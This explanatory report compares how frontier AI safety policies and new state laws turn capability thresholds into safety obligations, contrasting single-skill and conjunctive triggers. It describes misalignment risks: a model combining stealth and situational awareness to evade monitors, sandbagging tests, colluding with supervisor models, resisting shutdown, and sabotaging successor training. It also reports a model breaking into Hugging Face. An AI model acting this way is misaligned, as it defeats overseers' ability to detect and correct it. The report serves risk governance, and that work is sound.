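# Single-skill thresholds and aggregate capability profiles as triggers for safety obligations in frontier AI policies

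## What is a capability threshold, and what does crossing one require?

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model, set in advance, at which a developer's safety policy calls for extra safeguards. These safeguards protect against misuse of the model, harmful behaviour by the model itself, or theft of its weights (the numerical parameters needed to run a copy). Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, began publishing such policies in 2023. The dangers that recur most often in them are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluations.

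Most of the policies rely on if-then commitments. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer on the approach, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and it will delay release or further development if it needs time to prepare them. The commitment is conditional because strong safeguards are expensive and technically hard, and most models do not need them. People who disagree about whether or when dangerous models will arrive can still agree on such a rule, because it costs little more than testing until they do. The same paper acknowledges that the approach works much less well for harms that build up over many small incidents than for dangers a developer can prevent in advance.

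### An invented model, from testing to release

Suppose the developer of a model called Larkspur has a policy with one if-then commitment, modelled on the Carnegie Endowment's worked example. The commitment concerns a malicious person with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant experience. If Larkspur's advice could give this person more than a 10 percent chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon, the developer must make sure that determined users cannot get the advice and that terrorists are highly unlikely to get hold of the model's weights.

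Nobody can test the "if" part directly, since the ideal experiment would have volunteers build weapons, so the developer uses substitutes (the figures here are invented). It starts with 200 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work, on which human specialists average 70 percent. A model that could stand in for a specialist should score about as well, so the developer sets its alert at 50 percent, which leaves a safety margin of 20 points below the level thought dangerous. Larkspur scores 38 percent at the first attempt. Then a team that specialises in drawing out a model's best performance gives it better prompts, software tools and some further training, and its score rises to 57 percent, which is above the alert.

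The developer follows up with a slower study, in which 40 volunteers without laboratory experience attempt a harmless task that resembles the hardest step of weapons production. Nine of the 20 who have Larkspur's help succeed, compared with five of the 20 who have only a search engine. The difference is 20 percentage points, but because the groups are so small, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about minus 9 to plus 49. Larkspur might therefore provide anything from no help to a great deal. Under the developer's policy, an unresolved result counts as a crossing, so the developer classifies Larkspur as having reached the threshold.

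The "then" part of the commitment now takes effect. The developer trains Larkspur to refuse dangerous requests, adds a second system that monitors conversations, and moves the weights to more secure storage. A red team, a group that attacks the safeguards on purpose, finds wording that gets past them. The developer fixes the gap, the red team's second attempt fails, and Larkspur goes on sale a month late. If the fix had failed, the commitment would have kept the model off the market. Under the Carnegie Endowment's version, a developer that cannot meet the security requirement should not even store such a model.

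### Capability, threshold, test and obligation

Four separate things appear in this story, and news that a model has "crossed a threshold" can blur them.

| | In the Larkspur case | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous capability | What Larkspur can really do for an attacker | Nobody observes it directly |
| Capability threshold | The description in the policy: a novice, six months, more than a 10 percent chance | The description names the wrong ability or the wrong level |
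| Indicator test | The 200 questions, with an alert at 50 percent | The score misrepresents what the model can do |
| Obligation | Refusals, monitoring, secure storage, delay if needed | The required measures are weak, or nothing ties them to the threshold |

A test score doesn't by itself establish that a model has the real-world ability a threshold describes. Larkspur's score of 57 percent set off the alert, but it didn't show that any novice could build anything. The ability is also only a proxy for the harm people care about. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) defend using this proxy in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* because estimates of risk are still very unreliable. They argue that a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk, and are a better guide to that risk than the computing power used in training.

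A policy can also lack a link between threshold and obligation. METR compared twelve published policies and found deployment safeguards in all of them, but capability thresholds in only nine and conditions for halting development in eight. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of outside experts grades AI companies. The panel criticised xAI because no procedure connected a breach of its thresholds to a decision about deployment, and argued that such thresholds are not binding, however carefully the company measures them.

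### Single-skill, conjunctive and aggregate triggers

A trigger is a rule that specifies what evidence about a model creates an obligation for its developer. Triggers differ in how many abilities they cover and how they combine them.

A single-skill threshold requires safeguards once a model reaches a set level in one capability, whatever its other abilities. Similarly, a driver over the legal blood alcohol limit commits an offence, however good their eyesight or reflexes. A policy can have several single-skill thresholds, for example one for weapons advice and another for hacking. It is still a single-skill design as long as crossing any one of them is enough to require safeguards.

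A model crosses a conjunctive threshold only when it has two or more specified capabilities together. Similarly, pharmacy software warns about a drug interaction when a customer has prescriptions for both medicines, but not for either one alone.

An aggregate score combines many results into one number, or uses one number as a proxy for general ability, and safety obligations apply when that number passes a set level. Lenders use credit scores in a similar way. Two applicants with the same score get the same terms, even if one has missed payments and the other has a short credit history. A capability profile preserves such differences by keeping the scores separate and considering them together.

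### False positives, false negatives and "we cannot rule it out"

Any of these triggers can be wrong in two ways. In a false positive, a developer treats a model as having a hazardous capability it lacks, which leads to delay, spending on security, and refusals that obstruct legitimate users such as biologists. In a false negative, a developer treats a model as lacking a hazardous capability it has, and so releases a dangerous model without protection.

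Testing produces both false positives and false negatives. The Carnegie Endowment's paper points out that a model may score well because it has memorised similar problems, which makes false positives more likely. It may also score badly because the testers prompted it poorly or withheld useful tools, which makes false negatives more likely. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds a newer cause of false negatives: models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could stay hidden until after release.

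Developers have responded to the uncertainty with precautionary classifications. Bengio and colleagues describe several cases from 2025 in which a company applied stronger safeguards without confirming that a new model had crossed a threshold. In each case, the company had announced either that the model had set off an early warning or that it could not rule out that further testing would show a crossing.

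If better tests later show that such a model never had the capability, the classification was a false positive by the definition above, and it imposed real burdens. The developer still applied its rule correctly, because a rule to "add safeguards unless the evidence excludes the capability" depends on the evidence available at the time of the decision, which did not exclude it. Similarly, a hospital that isolates a patient with a suspected infection has not made a mistake if the laboratory result comes back negative. Under this kind of rule, it would be an error to release a model without safeguards while the question was open, even if the model turned out to be harmless.

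The case for such a rule is that a false negative does more harm than a false positive. If it is 100 times as harmful, treating the model as dangerous minimizes expected harm whenever the chance that it has the capability exceeds 1 in 101, or about 1 percent. Larkspur's trial left a much greater chance than that.

The Carnegie Endowment's paper concedes, however, that it will probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous capability completely. Taken literally, "we cannot rule it out" is therefore true of every model, so a trigger based on it would not distinguish between models. A precautionary rule needs to specify how much evidence of a capability's absence is enough, and much of the argument over particular models is about that standard of proof.

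### From voluntary policies to law

METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, to explain how they had chosen them, and in the extreme case not to develop or deploy a model at all. The commitments did not specify the type of threshold. Koessler and colleagues note that a company could define one by capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model.

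Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty, but not all of them have published a framework. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without a framework, including the French developer Mistral and China's Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. In mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute found that five of the nine leading companies it reviewed had published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

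The number of policies is a poor guide to their strength. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of them against risk-management criteria and found the commitments too vague to predict what a company would do. A company that adopted all of its peers' leading practices would score 54 percent, three times the median. The policies also change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from February 2026 or later, so whether a model has crossed a threshold can depend on which version applies. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do.

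Legislatures have begun to make the voluntary practice mandatory. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, applies most fully to "large frontier developers", which it identifies by training compute and annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control.

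The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses its capability thresholds, what mitigations it applies based on those assessments, how it uses outside assessors, and how it secures unreleased weights. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. False or misleading statements about compliance are unlawful unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

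Similarly, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include a large developer's failure to comply with its own framework. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version in March 2026 and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has since passed its own frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

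California and New York leave each developer to decide what level of ability should trigger safeguards and whether one skill is enough. The law then holds the developer to its written policy, so an ambiguous "and" or "or" in that policy can become a legal question.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more prescriptive about the form thresholds take. The code is voluntary and helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. More than two dozen companies had signed it by December 2025. In the passage that METR reproduces, signatories must define tiers of model capability for each systemic risk, and they may add other measures such as risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached.

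In response to the new rules, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, which explains how the company's practices line up with the California act and the EU code. Its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its decisions about the most serious risks and covers internal practices that go beyond legal requirements.

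## How do current frameworks turn skills into triggers?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each set several capability thresholds, and crossing any one of them has consequences for the developer. The companies differ in what a single threshold covers. Some thresholds describe one skill, others describe several skills that a model must have together, and one of Anthropic's also depends on the work people give the system.

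OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reached version 2 in April 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting it. By then, one of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another, Astra, seemed close to the framework's highest cyber threshold. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached that threshold, a decision still made under version 2. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 in April 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, still used that version in mid-November.

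### Which dangers get a threshold

A skill can only trigger safeguards if the developer has decided to watch for it. OpenAI makes that decision with a test of severity and four other criteria. By severe harm OpenAI means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is a far higher bar than California's law sets. A capability becomes a "tracked category" if the risk it creates is:

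- plausible, meaning that someone can trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm;
- measurable, meaning that OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm;
- severe, in the sense just given;
- net new, meaning that nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with that kind of attacker, using the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI;
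- instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel the harm at once, or that no feasible remedy can prevent it.

Three categories qualify for tracking under OpenAI's framework: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI puts other capabilities that could contribute to severe harm into "research categories", which have no thresholds of their own. A potentially severe risk can therefore lack a threshold because it isn't measurable. Version 1 of the framework had a model autonomy category. Version 2 split it up, and only self-improvement became a tracked category. OpenAI moved long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of actions towards a goal without human direction) and autonomous replication to the research categories because it considered their threat models immature.

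Google identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then defines a "critical capability level" as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to do so. Suppose a path to a disastrous cyberattack has four steps, and attackers can manage one of them unaided. The minimal set then contains the three abilities the attackers lack. A model with only two of the three cannot complete that path, and unrelated skills, such as writing poetry, make no difference.

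Google's method can produce a threshold for one skill or for a combination, depending on the path to harm. In its published levels, however, Google mostly describes the resulting harm and does not list the relevant abilities, so a reader can't tell which ones count or whether a model must have all of them. Google's assessors decide this when they choose tests, and they also have to consider abilities that matter in every domain, such as reasoning, tool use and agency.

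Anthropic's policy sets four "capability or usage" thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research in key domains. Anthropic gives no list of criteria, but it reserves the policy for the gravest outcomes, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and covers wider legal duties in separate documents.

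### Biological and chemical weapons

All three companies have thresholds for this danger that look similar, but they differ in whom a model has to help, and how much, to meet them.

OpenAI divides each tracked category into two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice here is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field. A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the agents that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention puts in its most serious class. It also reaches Critical if, once connected to laboratory tools and equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention.

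The lower of Anthropic's two weapons thresholds also concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. But the model must significantly help them both to create or obtain such weapons and to deploy them, and the weapons must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. On a literal reading, a model that helped a novice produce a weapon but gave no help with deploying it would meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

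Anthropic's higher threshold covers new weapons that could do damage on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. It applies when a model can replace the scarce specialists, perhaps a few hundred people worldwide, whose expertise is now the main barrier. With the model's help, a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs of leading programmes, could get from design through testing and formulation to dissemination without recruiting one of those specialists. This is demanding, because a team whose model excelled at design but failed at formulation would still need an expert. Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold in May 2026 to match the threat of concern more closely.

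Google distinguishes its two levels by the amount of harm, and neither level depends on whether the weapon is new. Its domain is also wider, because it includes radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches the critical level if, in a set of reference scenarios, it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. It reaches the lower level if its help to the same actors in the same scenarios creates a material risk of attacks that would cause significant but not severe harm.

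Each company also has to choose a baseline for measuring how much a model helps. OpenAI compares the model's help with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and Google compares it with a world that has no generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares it with a world that has only the best models of 2023. Fixing the baseline matters because small improvements add up. If a developer compared each model only with the one before, a series of models could enable a novice to build a weapon even though no single model added much help.

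OpenAI's tests are narrower than its threshold, which covers both biological and chemical threats. OpenAI prioritizes biological evaluations because biological threats could be more severe, and it uses them as indicators for the whole category. A model much better at chemistry than at biology could therefore cross the written threshold without the tests detecting it.

### Cyberattacks

OpenAI's cyber category shows that a single-skill threshold can cover a combination of skills. A model reaches the High threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. Automating a whole operation takes planning, persistence and a range of technical skills. Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities is a narrower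 skill, but it is enough by itself to reach the threshold.

The Critical threshold again has two routes. One is the ability to find and build working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many hardened, critical systems, without human intervention. The other is the ability to devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal. In OpenAI's plainer account of the rating it gave Astra, such a model can attack many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". Autonomy is therefore part of the definition, and a model that needed an expert to direct it at every step would not qualify as Critical, however good it was at finding flaws. For High, the framework mentions long-range autonomy in its description of the risk but not in the threshold itself, and this placement later led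 to a dispute.

A model reaches Google's one cyber level if it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The wording covers both an assistant that makes a human attacker more effective and an agent that works alone. It doesn't specify how much uplift is sufficient, so Google has more room for judgement than OpenAI, and outsiders have less basis for checking its decisions.

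Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. OpenAI would rate a model High or Critical if it matched the best human hackers, even if it knew little biology and did only routine work. Google would probably conclude that the same model had reached the critical level. Hacking skill alone would not take the model across any of Anthropic's four thresholds, though it could contribute to a finding that a misaligned system was capable of sabotage. Anthropic could also still have duties under California's law.

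### Manipulation

Of the three, only Google has a threshold for manipulation. A model reaches it if, over the course of its interactions with people, it can systematically and substantially change their beliefs and behaviour in identified high-stakes contexts, and if this could reasonably result in additional expected harm on a severe scale. Because the threshold requires a change in both beliefs and behaviour, it would not cover a model that changed users' opinions but not their behaviour, such as how they vote, spend money or take their medicine.

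Google calls its manipulation threshold exploratory and says the research behind it is at an early stage. It also expects harm from manipulation to develop more slowly than harm from weapons, and thinks society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. If so, manipulation would be unlikely to meet OpenAI's requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI's framework does cover manipulation as part of another skill, long-range autonomy, which it defines to include successful social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) where an attack needs it.

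### Misaligned systems

A model is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Expertise in one dangerous subject is a poor guide to this risk, because the risk need not involve a malicious user who would exploit that expertise. The model itself would have to act on an unintended goal without being noticed, which takes several abilities at once. All three companies therefore use some combination of abilities as a trigger for this risk.

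Google's framework is the most explicit about how skills become triggers. Version 3.1 introduced "tracked capability levels", which lie below the critical levels and cover significant risks as well as severe ones. One applies to weapons, as described above. The other combines stealth, the ability to get round basic oversight, with situational awareness, the ability to discover and use relevant details of the model's setting. A model reaches this level when its reasoning gives it enough of both abilities that Google cannot rule out that, without further safeguards, it would significantly undermine human control.

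Either skill would be much less worrying without the other. A model that can identify exactly which of its actions a monitor records will still get caught if it cannot avoid the monitor, and a model that could disable the monitor has no reason to try if it can't tell the monitor is there. Requiring both skills makes the threshold harder to reach, but the precautionary phrase "cannot rule out" makes it easier.

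OpenAI has no tracked category for misalignment. It relies on the research categories to alter its response to models that are dangerous for some other reason. There are five, each with a potential response:

- Long-range autonomy. If a model is High or Critical in any tracked category, OpenAI requires a report on its safeguards against misalignment.
- Undermining safeguards, which includes deceiving people, colluding with the models that supervise it, or planting weaknesses in protective code. For a model that is High or Critical in any tracked category, the case that its safeguards are adequate has to hold up against this behaviour too.
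- Sandbagging, or performing differently in tests than in real conditions. OpenAI either finds a way of testing that overcomes it or assumes a cautious upper bound for what the model can do.
- Autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources. The response is to promote this to a tracked category.
- Nuclear and radiological capabilities. OpenAI increases safeguards in consultation with the US government.

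OpenAI's treatment of autonomy and the undermining of safeguards comes closest to a conjunctive threshold, which would require two skills together. A tracked skill determines whether a model is High, and these research skills then affect what OpenAI must show about its safeguards. A model with great autonomy but no High capability would require neither the report nor the stronger case. OpenAI also sets no level at which autonomy begins to count, and will not set one until the category matures.

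Anthropic's threshold depends on both a model's capabilities and how it is used. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and for subterfuge. These features together must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside major AI companies, where a system might influence how its successors are trained or tamper with evidence about their safety, and later in government.

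The same model can therefore meet the threshold in one deployment and not in another. As a help-desk assistant that drafts replies for staff to approve, it has little access and nobody depends on it for anything critical. Installed in its developer's research group, with permission to edit training code that few people review, it may meet the threshold with the same weights. The developer can then reduce the danger by withdrawing access, an option that a pure capability threshold does not offer. Testing a model once, before release, isn't enough, because reliance on it can grow for months afterwards. Anthropic's reporting schedule partly accounts for this growth. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a model. It must also publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater misalignment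 risks than those it has already analysed.

### From test results to thresholds

Google gives the most detailed account of how evidence leads to a decision. Before it first releases a new frontier model externally, it runs "early warning evaluations" based on its threat scenarios, using the tools and computing power that users are likely to have. It also sets an "alert threshold" for each critical level, which may draw on expert opinion as well as scores. The alert is meant to go off early enough that no model reaches the critical level before the next full assessment.

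The right place for an alert depends on how fast models improve. Suppose models become dangerous at 80 points on some test and gain about 10 points between assessments. An alert at 70 then gives just enough warning. If the gain rises to 20 points, a model that scores 65 will not trigger the alert and could reach 85 by the next assessment. Google can respond to faster progress by testing more often or by moving the alert, to preserve what it calls its safety buffer.

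An alert requires Google to work out how close the model is to the critical level and to draw up a response plan. Most plans will include safeguards, but if the model is well short of the level and its risks are acceptable, the plan may consist only of a new alert threshold. Setting a new threshold is reasonable when a test has proved too easy, though outsiders will find the change hard to check because the framework gives no figures for the alerts.

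General ability plays a small part in this process. When Google updates a model it has already assessed, it considers factors such as size and performance on general benchmarks to decide whether the change is large enough to need another assessment. Thresholds for specific skills then determine what the developer must do about the results.

Because OpenAI releases models so often, it relies on tests it can run quickly and occasionally checks them against slower, deeper studies. Anthropic declines to name the decisive tests in advance because, it says, nobody can yet specify them well. Its current policy requires the company to establish through analysis and argument whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are adequate. Earlier versions were stricter in form. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, they tied capability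 levels to required protections called AI Safety Levels and committed the company to pause if it could not provide them.

### Consequences, and who decides on them

At OpenAI, obligations depend on the category as well as the level. A model that is High in biology needs strong security and safeguards against misuse before outside release. One that is High in cybersecurity needs the same, plus safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. For self-improvement, High requires only the security controls. If a model reaches Critical in any of the three categories, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security that would meet a Critical standard.

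Google has no equivalent halt. For the misuse levels, its deployment rules cover only external release, so it can keep developing the model and using it internally. Before release, decision-makers must judge the remaining risk acceptable, and at a critical level they need a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are good enough. For the stealth level, Google also examines risky internal uses and, if it finds the risk unacceptable, adds measures such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. It can accept the risk without these measures if it judges the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make its abilities dangerous.

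Google recommends the same protection for model weights at all its critical misuse levels. This protection, which it calls level 2+ after a scale from the research organisation RAND, is designed to resist insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. For weapons, Google's reason is that the people a model would help most are unlikely to be capable of a sophisticated theft. For hacking, states might well try to steal the model, but Google expects automated defences to limit the damage and thinks stronger security would hold back innovation too much. It can also accept weaker protection if that matches what other developers provide for similar models, so another company's lax security can lower what one of Google's thresholds requires.

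Anthropic separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For known weapons, it promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, including classifiers that screen conversations, rewards for people who report ways around them, and security controls. This threshold therefore mostly preserves existing practice rather than triggering new obligations. For novel weapons, Anthropic will extend protections of at least that strength to more uses of its models. Its industry-wide recommendation goes further and would probably mean security at RAND's level 4, but Anthropic does not commit to following such recommendations unilaterally. For misaligned systems, Anthropic itself mainly plans to report on their abilities, tendencies and monitoring, and on the level of risk.

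All three companies decide for themselves whether their models have crossed a threshold. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards. Senior management can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Google refers only to "the appropriate governance function". At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision and inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. The board and the trust must give explicit approval if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks.

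The table compares the designs and summarizes the thresholds for automated AI research. Anthropic's is particularly important because, as Zinner reports, the company announced in November 2026 that it had met that threshold.

| Framework and trigger | What the developer measures | How skills combine | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: tracked categories | Ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or self-improvement | Any one category is enough; some definitions include autonomy | Management, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice, with board oversight | High: safeguards that vary by category. Critical: a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
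| OpenAI: research categories | Long-range autonomy, sandbagging, undermining of safeguards, replication, nuclear and radiological skills | Autonomy and undermining of safeguards change the response to a model already rated High or Critical | As above | Potentially a misalignment report, a stronger safeguards case or a more cautious reading of scores |
| Google: critical capability levels | Contribution to severe harm through weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation; acceleration or automation of AI research | A minimal set of capabilities for each path to harm; any one level is enough | An unnamed "governance function" | A safety case before outside release; a recommended level of security |
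| Google: tracked level for weapons | Help that creates a material risk of significant harm | One domain is enough | As above | A risk assessment and proportionate safeguards before outside release |
| Google: tracked level for misalignment | Stealth and situational awareness | Conjunctive: both together | As above | Periodic risk assessments, which include risky internal uses |
| Anthropic: two weapons thresholds | Help for people with basic training; replacement of rare specialists | Either threshold is enough, but each needs help with several stages | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and trust | Existing protections continue, and cover more uses for novel weapons |
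| Anthropic: misaligned systems | Autonomy, capacity for subterfuge, reliance and access | Conjunctive: abilities and conditions of use together | As above | Public reports on abilities, tendencies, monitoring and risk |
| Anthropic: automated research | Replacement of its research staff, or a doubled pace of AI progress linked to automation | Either is enough | As above | Security projects, logging of critical development work and outside review |

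## When is one skill enough to make severe harm possible?

The frameworks tend to set single-skill thresholds for weapons and hacking, but to require several abilities together for misaligned systems. The reason is that severe harm takes several steps, and an AI model, a person or ordinary tools can carry out each one. One skill in a model is therefore enough when people and ordinary tools can already do the other steps. A model that acts alone has to do every step itself, so it needs several skills at once.

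### Harm as a chain of steps

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines a risk scenario as an ordered chain of events that leads from a hazard to a harm. The outcome depends on the attackers, their targets and their methods, as well as on the model's capability.

The chain has a simple mathematical form. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate an attack's chance of success by multiplying the chances of its steps, where each chance assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

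P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose an attack has five steps, and the attackers have a 90 percent chance of completing each of the first four but only a 1 percent chance of completing the fifth. Their overall chance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.7 percent. If a model raises their chance at the fifth step to 50 percent, the overall chance rises to about 33 percent. If the model instead makes one of the other steps certain, the overall chance stays at about 0.7 percent. How much a model helps therefore depends almost entirely on whether it improves the weakest step.

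A model can also increase harm without making any single attack more likely to succeed. Anterola and colleagues define expected harm as the number of attempts, times the chance of success, times the harm per success. When a lack of expertise keeps most people from trying, a model that supplies it raises the number of attempts.

### Two fault trees

Safety engineers use fault trees to work out which combinations of causes are sufficient for an accident. The analyst starts with the accident and works backwards to its causes. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the first large-scale use was a 1975 study of US nuclear reactor safety. The standard text is the US nuclear regulator's *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981).

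In a fault tree, an AND gate means that an event happens only if all the causes below it are present, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* defines a minimal cut set as a smallest combination of basic causes that is enough to produce the top event. If the set has only one member, that cause is a single point of failure. Google's "minimal set of capabilities" is a similar idea but includes only what the model contributes.

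The first tree describes a human attacker who uses a model. A severe biological attack succeeds only if all of these conditions hold:

- a person or group intends mass harm;
- they have the money, time, materials and facilities;
- they have the practical skill for hands-on work;
- they have expert biological knowledge, from a trained member **or** a recruited specialist **or** an AI model whose safeguards fail.

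The minimal set that includes the model has four conditions for harm, and the model supplies only one of them, knowledge. If a group already meets the other three, the model's knowledge is enough to make the harm possible, so a threshold for the model can rest on that single skill. The same model may add little for a group that already includes a trained biologist, because either the biologist or the model can supply the knowledge. The frameworks therefore specify whom the model has to help.

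The tree also shows that whether biological knowledge deserves its own trigger depends on what would-be attackers can already do, which is disputed and which no test of the model can establish. If most of them lack practical skill as well as knowledge, a model that supplies only knowledge would still leave them unable to carry out an attack. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) offers a way to organise the inquiry, in which assessors treat each capability or other factor in turn as the bottleneck and ask what harm would follow if it were removed.

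In the second tree, a model causes severe harm on its own initiative. All of these conditions must hold:

- motive: the model pursues a goal that conflicts with its developer's intentions;
- autonomy: it can carry out a long series of actions without direction;
- stealth: it can avoid detection, **or** nobody is watching closely enough to stop it;
- access: people have given it access to something important, **or** it can obtain that access itself.

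In this case, no accomplice supplies what the model lacks. Motive isn't a skill, so even a complete set of ability scores wouldn't show whether the model has one. Under Google's framework, assessments of this risk therefore consider a model's tendencies as well as its abilities.

People can accidentally shorten the list of things a model needs to cause severe harm. If a company gives a model wide access and doesn't monitor it, the model needs only a motive and autonomy. A criminal who directs a model supplies the motive on purpose, and the model then needs autonomy and hacking skill. The number of skills that matter for a cyberattack or biological weapon therefore depends on what people and tools already provide.

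Whether one skill is enough to make severe harm possible depends on what other tools are available, and that changes over time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes AI as one component of a wider, changing infrastructure and predicts that developers will revise their thresholds as a result. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* describes a pessimistic scenario in which a moderate increase in society's vulnerability suddenly lets existing AI do much more damage. A model that was harmless at release may supply the missing step two years later because other tools have improved.

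Jackson and colleagues point out that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, which is rarely justified. Suppose each of the four conditions in the second fault tree has a 50 percent chance of holding. The chance that all four hold is about 6 percent if they are independent, but 50 percent if they always occur together. To the extent that a new generation of AI models improves at everything at once, an AND gate offers less protection than multiplying the probabilities would imply. A fault tree also contains only the paths that somebody thought of. Classical risk assessment assumes that engineers can specify most failures in advance, which Jackson and colleagues consider a poor fit for general-purpose AI.

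### Why an average can hide a dangerous skill

A scoring method is compensatory if strength in one area can offset weakness in another, as in an ordinary average. Many medical schools assess students at a series of stations, each with a simulated clinical task, and add up the marks. Homer and Russell (2021) point out in *Conjunctive standards in OSCEs* that a student could in theory fail most of the stations and still pass on the total. Many schools therefore also require a minimum number of passes, such as 11 stations out of 16.

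*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) accepts letting strength in one skill offset weakness in another for a purely descriptive index, but not where the intended use has a bottleneck or a red line. In the paper's example, no amount of mathematical skill makes up for an untraceable citation in a legal memo.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a family of averages to control how much compensation a score allows. For n ability scores s₁ to sₙ, the general formula is:

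Mₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

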